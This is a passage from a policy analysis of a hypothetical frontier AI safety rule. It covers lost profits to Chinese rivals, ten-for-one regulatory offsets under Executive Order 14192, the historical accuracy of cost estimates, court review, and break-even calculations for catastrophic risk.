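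Some of the costs are measurable. When Washington required licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Rental prices may also reflect the effects of restrictions. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times, as Asian data centers looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the rule caused the fall, the main count would include an American customer's saving but not a Malaysian owner's loss.

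An agency could try to infer the value of security from such costs. Suppose a chip rule costs American companies $3 billion a year in profits and sets Chinese developers back by three months. By imposing the rule, the government acts as if each month of lead were worth at least $1 billion a year. A hold that gave up two months of lead would then cost at least $2 billion a year in security alone.

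The inference is weak even with real numbers. Officials may have adopted the rule for other reasons, or without knowing what it would cost. They also change their minds. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China, ten months before BIS restricted remote access to them. An analyst would infer a low value for the American lead from the first decision and a high value from the second.

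### What talks with China could change

If China imposed the same 60-day hold on its own developers, the competitive cost of the example rule would largely disappear. American developers would lose few customers to Chinese rivals, at home or abroad, and the US lead would stay about the same. The losses in growth and health would remain, because users in both countries would still wait. Americans might also be safer if Chinese developers used the time to find dangerous capabilities, which would count as a domestic benefit.

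No such agreement exists. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it. Neither would make a Chinese developer hold back a commercial model.

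The agency should therefore keep a baseline without a Chinese hold and show a matching Chinese hold as an alternative scenario. It could also propose a shorter hold that lengthens if China adopts one. Supporters of acting first could argue that the United States can hardly ask China for a restriction it has not accepted itself. Opponents could answer that China has less reason to offer anything in return for a restriction already in force. Linking the two holds would partly answer that objection, but only if American inspectors could tell when a Chinese developer had finished its tests.

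### What to put in dollars

For the example rule, an agency could report lost profits of about $800 million a year, or $320 million if foreign models sold in the United States also had to wait, along with the range from the table. Before adding either figure to the total, the agency would have to subtract any profits already counted in its estimates of lost surplus or output. Developers' sales records could improve the estimate, particularly records of how many customers left when a Chinese model caught up.

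The agency should report the US lead over China in months, separately for public products and for models the government can already use. It can then describe in words how those months might affect cyber defense, intelligence or influence over technical standards. *Break-even analysis* could show how much a month would have to be worth to change the decision, but officials would still have to judge whether it was worth that much.

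## The 2025 ten-for-one order and the offsets a new AI rule would need

An agency that estimates an AI rule's cost in dollars may also have to find equal savings elsewhere. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, directs agencies to repeal at least ten regulations for each new one and to offset the new rule's full cost. A rule could therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still stall because the agency had no other regulations left to cut.

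### What the order requires

*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), issued by OIRA's acting head and known as M-25-20, sets out how agencies must apply the order. For each new regulatory action, an agency must complete ten deregulatory actions by the end of the fiscal year, and their savings must cover the whole cost of the new one. From fiscal 2026, each agency also has a yearly cap on the total cost it may add. The cap can be negative, which means the agency must reduce costs overall.

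A regulatory action is a final rule or guidance document that is significant under Executive Order 12866 and has a cost above zero. A deregulatory action can be almost any final action that lowers costs, including shortening a form or withdrawing a guidance letter. The example rule would normally count as one regulatory action despite its five parts, but OIRA can count a rule as more than one if the agency has bundled unrelated duties in it.

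The offset a rule needs depends on its costs, regardless of its benefits, though benefits still count under Executive Order 12866. Suppose a light AI rule costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million in harm, while a stricter one costs $150 million and prevents $500 million. The stricter rule has the larger net benefit, $350 million against $150 million, but it needs three times the offset.

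### The offset for $100 million a year

For this accounting, OIRA uses only the 7 percent discount rate and assumes that a rule lasts forever unless the agency gives a specific and credible reason for a shorter period. The present value of a permanent cost is then simple to calculate:

Present value = yearly cost ÷ 0.07

At a 7 percent discount rate, a rule's cost of $100 million a year has a present value of about $1.4 billion if it continues indefinitely, about twice the $702 million for ten years.

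A one-time saving offsets little of this. If the agency postponed a different $100 million-a-year reporting duty by one year, it would save the equivalent of $7 million a year forever, or 7 percent of what it needs. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* gives a similar example, in which a one-time saving of $200 million is worth only $14 million a year.

An expiry date would shrink the offset. If the AI rule ended after five years, the present value of its cost would be $410 million, less than a third of the permanent figure. AI changes so fast that an agency could probably defend a short period, especially if Congress wrote an end date into the law.

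Earlier savings also offset more than later ones, because OIRA discounts all costs and savings to 2024. A permanent saving of $82 million a year that began in 2025 is enough to offset a permanent cost of $100 million a year that begins in 2028.

Under M-25-20, an agency carrying out a new statute must measure costs against the world before that statute. This baseline makes the offset larger, because the agency would have to offset even the duties that Congress had spelled out in detail. Tests that developers already run would still be part of the baseline.

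### Does a hold need an offset?

M-25-20 does not directly address a rule that delays a product, but Question 25 covers the opposite case, in which an agency permits an activity that was previously off limits. The agency may count the full opportunity cost of the old restriction as a saving, measured as consumer surplus plus producer surplus, minus any fixed costs. For instance, an agency that let delivery drones fly beyond their operators' sight could claim the surplus from the new deliveries.

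The argument for treating a hold the same way is that imposing a 60-day hold must cost users and developers the same surplus that lifting it would save. M-25-20 also tells agencies to estimate costs using the methods of Circular A-4, which counts forgone surplus as a cost. Agencies would have little fixed cost to subtract from that surplus, because a developer has already paid to train a model by the time the hold begins.

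The argument against requiring offsets for losses from delay relies partly on the order's purpose. The order, as published in the Federal Register, sets a policy of reducing the "private expenditures required to comply with Federal regulations", and a user who waits two months for a better model spends nothing. Under M-25-20, agencies are also to follow their past conventions when an effect could be either a cost or a lost benefit, but they have no convention for delayed AI models. An agency that usually counts deaths on the benefit side might do the same with the health losses from a hold, in which case those losses would need no offset.

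The agency could also try to leave the loss out by describing it in words, without a dollar value, and arguing that estimates from $350 million to $316 billion a year are too uncertain to offset. OIRA decides case by case how much weight to give such costs, depending on how large and how certain they are.

The symmetry argument is stronger, at least for surplus, because M-25-20 adopts the Circular's methods. The table shows how much depends on that argument. Its figures for the hold come from the invented growth scenarios and use lost output as a proxy for lost surplus. Its figures for the other duties assume that the baseline includes current practice, state laws and the White House accord.

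| Part of the example rule | Yearly cost | Offset needed | Share of all federal savings in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All duties except the hold, low | $17 million | $0.24 billion | 0.1 percent |
| All duties except the hold, high | $183 million | $2.6 billion | 1.2 percent |
| Hold, slow adoption of AI | $350 million | $5 billion | 2.4 percent |
| Hold, moderate gains | $5.3 billion | $76 billion | 36 percent |
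| Hold, average of all scenarios | $12 billion | $171 billion | 81 percent |

An agency could plausibly find $2.6 billion in savings. It could hardly find $76 billion without help from the rest of the government.

### The national security exemption

The order exempts regulations "issued with respect to" a national security function, which appears to cover a rule meant to stop AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks. Under M-25-20's stricter test, the agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding rule, the agency and OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip public comment, which the law allows when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

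The second condition would be hard for a carefully prepared AI rule to meet. An agency that has spent a year collecting comments would find it hard to argue that it had no time for them. If the agency skips public comment to qualify, a court may decide that it lacked good cause and strike down the rule. The agency would also lose evidence that only developers have, such as what they already spend on testing.

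In practice, the exemption looks easier to get. When BIS loosened its policy on selling AI chips to China in January 2026, it declared the rule exempt because its primary direct benefit was national security. BIS cited the order itself and did not claim good cause. It skipped public comment under the export-control law. An agency writing a domestic safety rule could not use that shortcut unless Congress provided a similar one.

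The Commerce Department claims exemptions for other rules too. In *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, counts 93 planned or recent Commerce actions marked exempt, the most of any agency. It finds the connection to any exemption "murky" for some and suspects a number of the labels are mistakes.

The closest parallel to the example rule's reports is a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Congress ordered it in 2022, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed it in 2024. American Action Forum lists its cost at $1.3 billion and marks it as eligible for an exemption, so a rule that goes through public comment may still qualify for one. The rule was still unfinished in September 2026, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026),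 though the delay may be unrelated to the ten-for-one order.

### Other ways out

| Route | Condition | What the agency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Required by statute or a court | An explicit requirement with an explicit deadline | More time to find offsets |
| Emergency | A critical matter of health, safety, finance or security | Usually more time |
| Minimal cost | No fixed limit, but Clark's example is a present value of $50,000 | Full or partial exemption |
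| Federal budget savings | Substantial savings for the government | Possible exemption |
| White House exemption | A decision by the OMB director | Full exemption |

A law under which Commerce "may" regulate frontier AI would not meet the first condition. A law that required Commerce to issue a rule within 18 months would meet it, but the agency would still have to provide the offsets as soon as practicable. It might get no extra time for any duties it chose to add. Congress could remove the problem by exempting the rule in the statute, since an executive order cannot override a law.

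The example rule's cost would not qualify as minimal. The quarterly reports alone, at the low estimate of $335,000 a year, have a present value of $4.8 million, almost 100 times the amount in Clark's example. The budget exemption would not apply either, because an AI safety rule would cost the government money. The Department of Health and Human Services has claimed that exemption for a rule with 18.6 million hours of new paperwork, according to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026).

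Agencies can also carry over surplus deregulatory actions and savings indefinitely. A cabinet department counts as one agency, so savings from one Commerce bureau could offset the cost of an AI rule from another. If Commerce formally withdrew its 2024 proposal on AI reporting, the withdrawal could count as one of the ten actions, though it would bring no savings. A department that lacks enough offsets can ask the OMB director to approve a transfer from another agency.

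The order's broadest exemption has no criteria. The OMB director may exempt any rule, and must do so if the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks. A single request from either official could therefore exempt an AI rule from the offset requirement.

### What agencies have saved so far

In fiscal 2025, agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, and saved $211.8 billion, according to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. The White House (2025) put the savings at over $600 per American. This figure is the present value of savings over all future years, equivalent to about $44 per person a year at a 7 percent discount rate.

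The Commerce Department contributed nine deregulatory actions and no regulatory ones, and its savings rounded to zero at the nearest million dollars. If it had issued an AI rule with only those credits, it would have been one action short of the required ten and would have had almost none of the savings needed to offset the rule's cost. American Action Forum counted another 64 deregulatory Commerce actions in the July 2026 agenda, so the department should easily find ten, but it may have much more trouble finding enough savings.

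The government-wide ratio overstates how much agencies deregulated. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) points out that 428 of the 646 actions were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials, while only significant actions counted on the regulatory side. The Treasury Department reported 61 percent of the savings, and its list consists mainly of tax notices and rulings declared obsolete, some about provisions that Congress had repealed years earlier. Homeland Security took credit for rescinding a chemical-security program whose legal authority had lapsed in 2023. Nobody outside the government can check the savings, because OIRA has not published a worksheet for each action.

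The Treasury savings may be more real than that suggests. American Action Forum's *Checking In on Operation Deregulation* (2026) attributes $84 billion in savings to a 2025 Treasury rule that ended nearly all reporting on who owns private companies. If OIRA's total includes that rule, about two thirds of Treasury's savings came from removing a reporting requirement that was in force.

OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projected savings of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2026. By July 2, the think tank American Action Forum had counted $1.1 trillion. Almost all of that came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with recent limits on tailpipe emissions. All other actions saved a net total of about $18 billion. American Action Forum counted about seven deregulatory actions for each regulatory one,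 below the order's target of ten, though its count covers only published rules with measurable effects.

In October the EPA put the savings from its deregulation at more than $1.6 trillion (WMAL, *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation*, 2026). The law professor Dan Farber calls the claim "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026).

With the OMB director's approval, the EPA could transfer enough credits from the endangerment repeal to meet the AI rule's offset requirement. The repeal's disputed savings of $1.09 trillion are more than 400 times the $2.6 billion needed for the example rule's other duties, and 7 percent of them would cover the hold under moderate gains. If the savings are not real, the transfer would satisfy the order without offsetting the AI rule's actual costs. Even if they are real, they go mostly to carmakers and drivers, and AI developers would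 still pay the full cost of the rule.

The agency caps are harder to assess because OIRA had not released the fiscal 2026 allowances by spring 2026. Its *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, published that spring, said only that they would be released "in the future". A cap for Commerce would be more useful to the drafters of an AI rule than the government-wide total is.

### The case for a regulatory budget, and the case against

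Congress limits what an agency can spend from the Treasury, but normally sets no limit on what the agency can make companies spend. Supporters of regulatory budgets want to cap that spending too. A cap gives officials a reason to look for old rules that no longer work, which they otherwise tend to put off. Owens (2026), in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, credits the ten-for-one order with disciplined review and large savings.

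The fall in new rules is better evidence of the budget's effect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, which was critical of the accounting, found that economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Part of that drop is normal, because outgoing administrations rush to finish rules in their last year. Trump's first term began with only 23. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) still concludes that the budget "largely constrained new costs".

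The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues in *Trump's New "10-Out, 1-In" Executive Order* that a cap on regulation makes sense only if there is some right total amount of it, and that there cannot be one while new industries, including AI, keep creating new harms. The group also argues that every new rule must already pass a cost-benefit test, so a cap can only block rules that would leave the country better off.

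Supporters of a cap can reply that agencies write their own cost-benefit analyses and may make their own rules look better than they are. A cap limits the damage when they do. But it blocks or hinders good rules as well as bad ones, and it rewards an agency for underestimating costs.

Under M-25-20, an agency may not justify a repeal by citing its need for an offset, so each repeal has to make sense on its own merits. An agency should carry out such a repeal whether or not anyone proposes an AI rule. The ten-for-one requirement therefore helps only if officials would otherwise have neglected good repeals, which is plausible for a department with many old rules. An agency issuing an AI rule would have to look for repeals in other industries, since there are hardly any federal AI rules to repeal.

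### A block or a tax?

For reports, tests, security and audits, the order would mostly add work for officials. Commerce would have to complete ten repeals and find up to $2.6 billion in savings, or ask for a transfer. Agencies with costly rules have managed this. American Action Forum counted 13 regulatory rules issued in 2026 by late summer, at a total cost of $45.9 billion, or an average of $3.5 billion each. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) lists another 45 major rules in progress that agencies label as regulatory.

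The order would probably block the 60-day hold if OIRA required the agency to offset lost surplus, refused an exemption and did not allow a transfer. The White House makes all three decisions, and it could also stop the rule during ordinary review. The order is therefore most likely to decide the outcome when the White House neither supports nor opposes an AI rule and the agency has to compete with others for credits and attention. No company could sue to enforce the offset, because neither the order nor M-25-20 creates legal rights. Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, an agency that missed its targets must send OMB a plan for catching up.

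The agency would also have a reason to change the rule before anyone blocked it. It could shorten the hold, let some customers use the model early, or replace the hold with an informal request. The administration has already used requests. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system for AI models, based on a framework the administration had not published.

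M-25-20 covers significant guidance and binding orders as well as rules, so an informal system might still need offsets, though a truly voluntary one probably would not. Users would lose as much from a 30-day wait under a voluntary system as under a binding rule, but no agency would have to estimate the loss.

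## Why costs look easier to count than benefits

Many of the costs of an AI safety rule can be counted from records, such as auditors' invoices, security engineers' salaries and the hours compliance officers log. The main benefit is a catastrophe that doesn't happen, which leaves no record. For audits, it is roughly right to call the cost estimates solid and the benefit estimates guesswork, but audits are a small part of the total cost.

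### The costs side by side

The table lists the estimates for the example rule. The ratio is the highest estimate divided by the lowest. The figures for reports, audits, testing and security are calculated as if developers do none of this work today.

| Cost | Unit | Who supplies the data | Lowest and highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Positions | Budget offices | $2 million to $9 million a year | 4.5 |
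| Quarterly reports | Burden hours | The agency and companies that comment | $0.3 million to $5.7 million a year | 17 |
| Outside audits | Auditor-days | Auditors and developers | $4.4 million to $50 million a year | 11 |
| Testing and security | Staff, equipment and computing | Developers | $74 million to $800 million a year | 11 |
| Profits lost to foreign rivals | Dollars of profit | Developers' sales records | $32 million to $4 billion a year | 125 |
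| Growth lost to the hold | National output | Economic forecasters | $0.35 billion to $316 billion a year | About 900 |
| Health lost to the hold | Deaths, or life years | Medical researchers | $0 to $6.5 trillion, once | No limit, because the lowest is zero |
| Companies that never start | Firms or funding rounds | Investment records, years later | No estimate for this rule | None |

The costs with the narrowest ranges are also the smallest. Reports, audits and government staff together cost at most $65 million a year, about 1 percent of the $5.3 billion lost to the hold in the moderate-gains scenario.

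The ratios depend partly on which scenarios an analyst includes. Excluding explosive growth lowers the highest estimate of lost growth to $21 billion and the ratio to 60, still well above the ratio for reports. A narrow range can also be misleading. The drug-delay studies put the cost of the holds at $200 million to $350 million a year, a ratio of less than two, but this assumes that an AI model is worth as much as an average drug.

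The large costs are uncertain for much the same reasons as the benefits. The growth estimate depends on guesses about what future models will add to output, and the benefit estimate on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is, how much damage it would do, and how much of the risk the rule removes.

### Who shows up to argue

Some supporters of AI regulation argue that cost-benefit analysis is biased against it. If the example rule costs ten developers $183 million a year, each pays about $18 million and can afford lawyers and economists to contest it. If the rule is worth $1 billion a year to the public, the average American gains about $3 and has little reason to read the proposal.

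The benefits are also hard to see afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule cut the yearly chance of some disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. With or without the rule, almost every year would pass without a disaster. After ten such years, supporters and opponents could still disagree about whether the rule had worked or been unnecessary, and the record would not settle the dispute.

Lopsided participation in rulemaking appears to affect cost estimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a study of water-pollution rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote between 1972 and 1978. The affected industries sent most of the comments, including nearly all of those on specific costs and pollution limits. Environmental groups commented rarely and in general terms. EPA loosened the rules and raised its cost estimates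 between the draft and final versions.

The contents of a proposal can be lopsided too. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule on reporting cyberattacks, has 25 tables, of which 23 cover affected organizations, reports or costs and one summarizes losses from cyber events.

But many of the costs of a frontier AI rule are as hard to see as its benefits. Patients waiting for a treatment and founders who give up on a startup are unlikely to file comments. The bias is toward effects that fall heavily on a few organizations, and those include only some of the costs. Developers do have a reason to speak up for their waiting customers, because they lose sales during the same 60 days, whereas nobody earns money when a pandemic doesn't happen.

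### How accurate past cost estimates were

One reply to the charge of bias is that agencies have often overestimated costs. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. Total costs were lower than forecast for 14 of the rules and higher for only three.

The three researchers worked at Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research group. They looked for rules that had both an agency cost estimate and a detailed study done after the rule took effect. Such studies are rare because agencies have little reason to check their own forecasts. After talking to more than 50 experts, they found only 25 suitable rules for their 1999 draft. They called a forecast accurate if the later cost fell within the agency's error range or within 25 percent of its single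 best estimate.

They also separated the cost of each unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, from the number of units. In the draft, EPA's forecasts of unit cost were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. Its forecasts of total cost were too high more often, largely because rules removed less pollution than expected. Some plants had been cleaner than the agency thought, and others did not comply. In those cases, both the costs and the benefits were smaller than forecast.

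Innovation explains many of the other errors. Power plants trying to reduce sulfur dioxide found that they could burn much more low-sulfur coal in old boilers than engineers had assumed. In another case, officials expected a limit on a chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three.

Harrington and colleagues also list what they call asymmetric error correction. A company has reason to complain about an estimate it thinks is too low, but it gains nothing by pointing out one that is too high. The comments on the 2024 AI reporting proposal fit this pattern, since all three trade associations called the 5,000-hour estimate too low.

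*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation? (2011)*, an EPA working paper, says the most widely credited explanation for overestimated costs is that regulators fail to anticipate innovation. Innovation could easily lower the cost of testing AI models, particularly if AI does some of the testing. Regulators could also misjudge how many developers a rule will cover, as they misjudged the number of polluting plants. If a rule covers five developers instead of the expected ten, its cost and benefit will both be lower than forecast.

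The sample is small and not typical of regulation in general. Eight of the 25 rules in the draft used market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, and agencies overestimated the costs of at least seven of those. The example rule has no such incentive. More importantly, the comparison covers only direct costs. In a list of cost categories adapted from earlier work, Harrington and colleagues note that regulatory analyses did not count discouraged investment or slower innovation. The record therefore provides some evidence about the costs of reports, tests and audits, but almost none about the growth or health costs of a hold.

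Benefit forecasts have a mixed record too. Resources for the Future later sponsored nine case studies containing 34 reviews of environmental rules. According to the Cato Institute, 10 of the 22 benefit estimates were at least 25 percent too high, six were relatively accurate and six were too low. An agency that lowered its cost estimate because past costs were lower than forecast would have some reason to lower its benefit estimate as well.

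### What courts ask for

Agencies leave many costs and benefits unquantified, as Executive Order 12866 allows. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37, or 22 percent, quantified at least some costs and some benefits.

The order creates no legal rights, so a company cannot sue just because an analysis falls short of it. The company can argue that the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, or that the agency ignored an economic duty in its own statute. Courts usually accept a disputed assumption if the agency reasonably explains it.

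The best-known exception is the D.C. Circuit's *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had required companies to include shareholders' nominees in the voting materials they send out for board elections. Shareholders qualified if they had held at least 3 percent of the voting power for three years. The SEC concluded that better-run boards would justify the cost.

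The court struck the rule down. Boards were likely to campaign against these candidates, and a commenter had reported that recent contests cost $800,000 to $3 million at smaller companies and $4 million to $14 million at larger ones. The SEC replied that some boards might choose not to campaign, but it had no evidence that boards ever did so, and it made no cost estimate of its own. If boards had campaigned at all 51 companies where the SEC expected nominations each year, the contests would have cost between $41 million and $714 million a year.

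The SEC also assumed frequent use when it estimated the savings to shareholders, but infrequent use when it discussed the costs to companies. The D.C. Circuit found that it had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake by assuming rapid progress when it describes the danger and slow progress when it estimates the cost of the hold.

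Some legal scholars argued that the court had overstepped its role and misread the economics. The ruling also rested partly on the SEC's special statutory duty to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. A frontier AI law might impose a similar duty or omit costs entirely, and that choice would affect how closely judges examine the analysis.

Two years later the same court upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule meant to help prevent financial crises. The rule required certain investment funds to register and report data, and the agency had described the benefit without putting a number on it. The court wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". In a 2018 book, Cass Sunstein, who once headed OIRA, argued that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a figure for its benefits, though he recommended a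 break-even analysis.

The two rulings are compatible because the SEC could have estimated the cost of board contests from existing data, while nobody had data on how many financial crises a reporting duty would prevent. By the same reasoning, an AI agency would have to estimate what audits cost but could describe catastrophic risk in words. The hold is a harder case because no one can observe the growth it would prevent, but developers have records of how quickly customers adopt new models, and a judge might ask why the agency never requested them.

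### Could the analysis stop an AI rule?

In mid-2024, cost-benefit analysis seemed unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule. Agencies withdrew only about 6 percent of rules during OIRA review, and OIRA returned fewer than 1 percent. Officials often wrote the analysis after choosing the policy, and a president who wanted a rule could override OIRA's economists. Courts struck down perhaps 30 percent of the rules they reviewed, but mostly for legal or procedural reasons.

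Several of those conditions have changed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The decision concerns the meaning of laws rather than the quality of economic analysis, so it affects cost estimates only indirectly. But an agency that stretched an old statute to cover AI would now be more likely to lose in court.

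The other changes came from the White House. Legis1 lists the return to the 2003 Circular, the review of independent regulators and the ten-for-one requirement. The lower threshold for economic significance also means a cheaper AI rule would need a full analysis.

An AI rule is therefore now at greater risk from the White House than from the courts. A judge will probably accept a reasonable explanation of an uncertain benefit, but that benefit does not count toward the offset requirement.

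### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

An agency can apply different standards to costs and benefits, as a dispute over air pollution shows. In a January 15, 2026, rule on gas turbines, EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing ozone and fine particles, or soot. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that EPA will still quantify the emissions while it considers other methods.

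EPA (2026) argues that its old estimates gave the public a "false sense of precision". It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a desert. EPA also argues that health effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner. The point about averages is reasonable, and EPA had intended the method as a screening tool for cases where full modeling wasn't feasible.

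But the same document reports costs to three significant figures. EPA puts the present value of the rule's added costs through 2032 at $19.4 million, using a 3 percent discount rate. For some turbines, it had no data on the equipment it expected owners to use, so it substituted the price of a different technology and acknowledged that the resulting estimate was probably too high. It also expects looser limits on certain efficient turbines to save $53.2 million to $106 million, assuming owners build two to four of them every five years.

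Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that EPA devoted only six lines to the uncertainty in its cost estimates. For decades, the agency had published ranges and probability distributions for health benefits, and outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed its methods. The 2003 Circular calls for that kind of treatment for both costs and benefits.

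An uncertain estimate can still settle a decision. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), EPA expected its 2024 soot standard to bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, against compliance costs of $590 million. Even the lower estimate could be almost 40 times too high before the costs exceeded the benefits. If the health gains were described only in tons of soot, readers who do not know how dangerous a ton of soot is would not see that margin.

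The change may have little effect on which rules EPA issues. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had used its dollar estimates mostly to win public support. EPA says it still considers health and will resume putting a dollar value on it when its models are good enough, but has given no date.

The soot standard has survived so far. King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, reports that in June the court rejected claims that EPA lacked the power to issue it. The ruling does not settle whether EPA may leave health gains without a dollar value in other rules.

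The high estimate of soot benefits is about twice the low one, though this range leaves out some sources of uncertainty. The high estimate of growth lost to the AI hold is about 900 times the low one. An agency that considered the soot estimate too uncertain to publish in dollars could hardly justify publishing the growth estimate.

### Break-even analysis in practice

Homeland security agencies have long had to justify rules against attacks that may never happen. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could not measure averted attacks, so it used break-even analysis with four attack scenarios for a proposed aircraft security rule. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, gave that analysis four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty but none for evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked.

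TSA did much less analysis for its airport body scanners. A second Mercatus Center review found that the agency neither estimated the benefits nor calculated a break-even point, and relied instead on anecdotes and broad references to classified reports. An AI agency could be tempted to do the same, since some evidence about bioweapons or cyberattacks will be secret. It could still publish the loss it assumed and the reduction in risk the rule would need to break even.

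The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* puts the cost of the proposed cyberattack-reporting rule at about $2.6 billion over 11 years, or $236 million a year, and US losses from cybercrime at over $450 billion in 2024. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented about 0.05 percent of those losses. If only a tenth of the losses fall on organizations that would have to report, it would need to prevent about 0.5 percent of what they lose. That share is still small, but a report can prevent losses only if someone reads it and warns the next target in time.

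Break-even analysis can also compare two measures against the same threat. In one set of airline security estimates, extra barriers to protect the cockpit when its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for all US aircraft, while the air marshal program cost about $1.2 billion. The marshals would have to remove almost 90 times as much risk to be as cost-effective. This comparison shows that the barriers should be considered first, even if the probability of a hijacking is unknown. An AI agency could use the same method to compare security for model weights with a 60-day hold.

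### How much risk a rule would have to remove

For a single kind of catastrophe, the break-even formula is:

Required cut in yearly risk = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the catastrophe

Suppose the catastrophe would cost the United States $1 trillion, which is equivalent to about 71,000 deaths at the health department's value of a statistical life. To break even, a rule costing $1 billion a year must cut the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. A rule costing $80 billion a year, about what the hold would cost based on Goldman Sachs's growth forecast before any corrections, must cut it by 8 percentage points.

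| Yearly cost of the rule | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $183 million (all duties except the hold) | 0.18 points | 0.018 points | 0.0018 points |
| $1 billion | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $12 billion (average growth loss from the hold) | 12 points | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |
| $80 billion | 80 points | 8 points | 0.8 points |

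These figures show what someone has to believe in order to support the rule on these grounds alone, and are not estimates of the actual risk. A rule cannot remove more risk than exists, so a cut of 8 percentage points requires a yearly risk of at least 8 percent to begin with. At that rate, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in ten years would be 57 percent.

The required risk is higher still if the rule works only part of the time. If testing and a hold would prevent one catastrophe in four, the yearly risk must be at least 0.4 percent for the $1 billion rule to break even and at least 32 percent for the $80 billion rule. But if the $1 billion rule also prevented $400 million a year of ordinary cybercrime, the cut in yearly risk needed to break even would fall from 0.1 to 0.06 percentage points.

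This method is weak because the assumed loss can determine the answer. If the loss is $10 trillion, even the $80 billion rule needs to reduce the risk by less than one percentage point to break even, and an agency that wanted a rule could keep raising the loss until the required reduction looked trivial. The agency should therefore explain how an AI model could cause each loss it assumes and show the results for smaller losses. An opponent can inflate the rule's cost just as easily by assuming explosive economic growth from AI.

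### The same standard for both sides

A fair analysis would apply the same standard of evidence to speculative costs and speculative benefits. Under a strict standard, the agency would put dollar values only on effects with a measured precedent, such as the costs of reports, tests, security and audits, and would describe lost growth and catastrophes in words. Under a looser standard, it would accept expert judgment and put dollar values on all of them. Either approach is defensible if the agency explains it.

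Mixing the two standards can produce almost any result. An agency that was strict about benefits and loose about costs could report $12 billion a year in lost growth and discuss bioweapons without giving a dollar figure. One that did the opposite could compare $183 million in compliance costs with a trillion-dollar disaster.

Even when an agency holds costs and benefits to the same standard, its totals may differ widely because the evidence for one may be better. To check that it is applying the same standard, the agency can ask whether it would accept each forecast if it supported the other side. In the invented scenarios for the hold, the 2 percent probability of explosive growth rests on judgment alone. If the agency accepts that number, it should also let experts estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic. If it rejects the experts' estimate for lack of data, it should drop explosive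 growth too, which would lower the average cost of the hold from $12 billion to about $6 billion a year. The reduction in the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss needed to offset that cost would then fall from 1.2 percentage points to 0.6.
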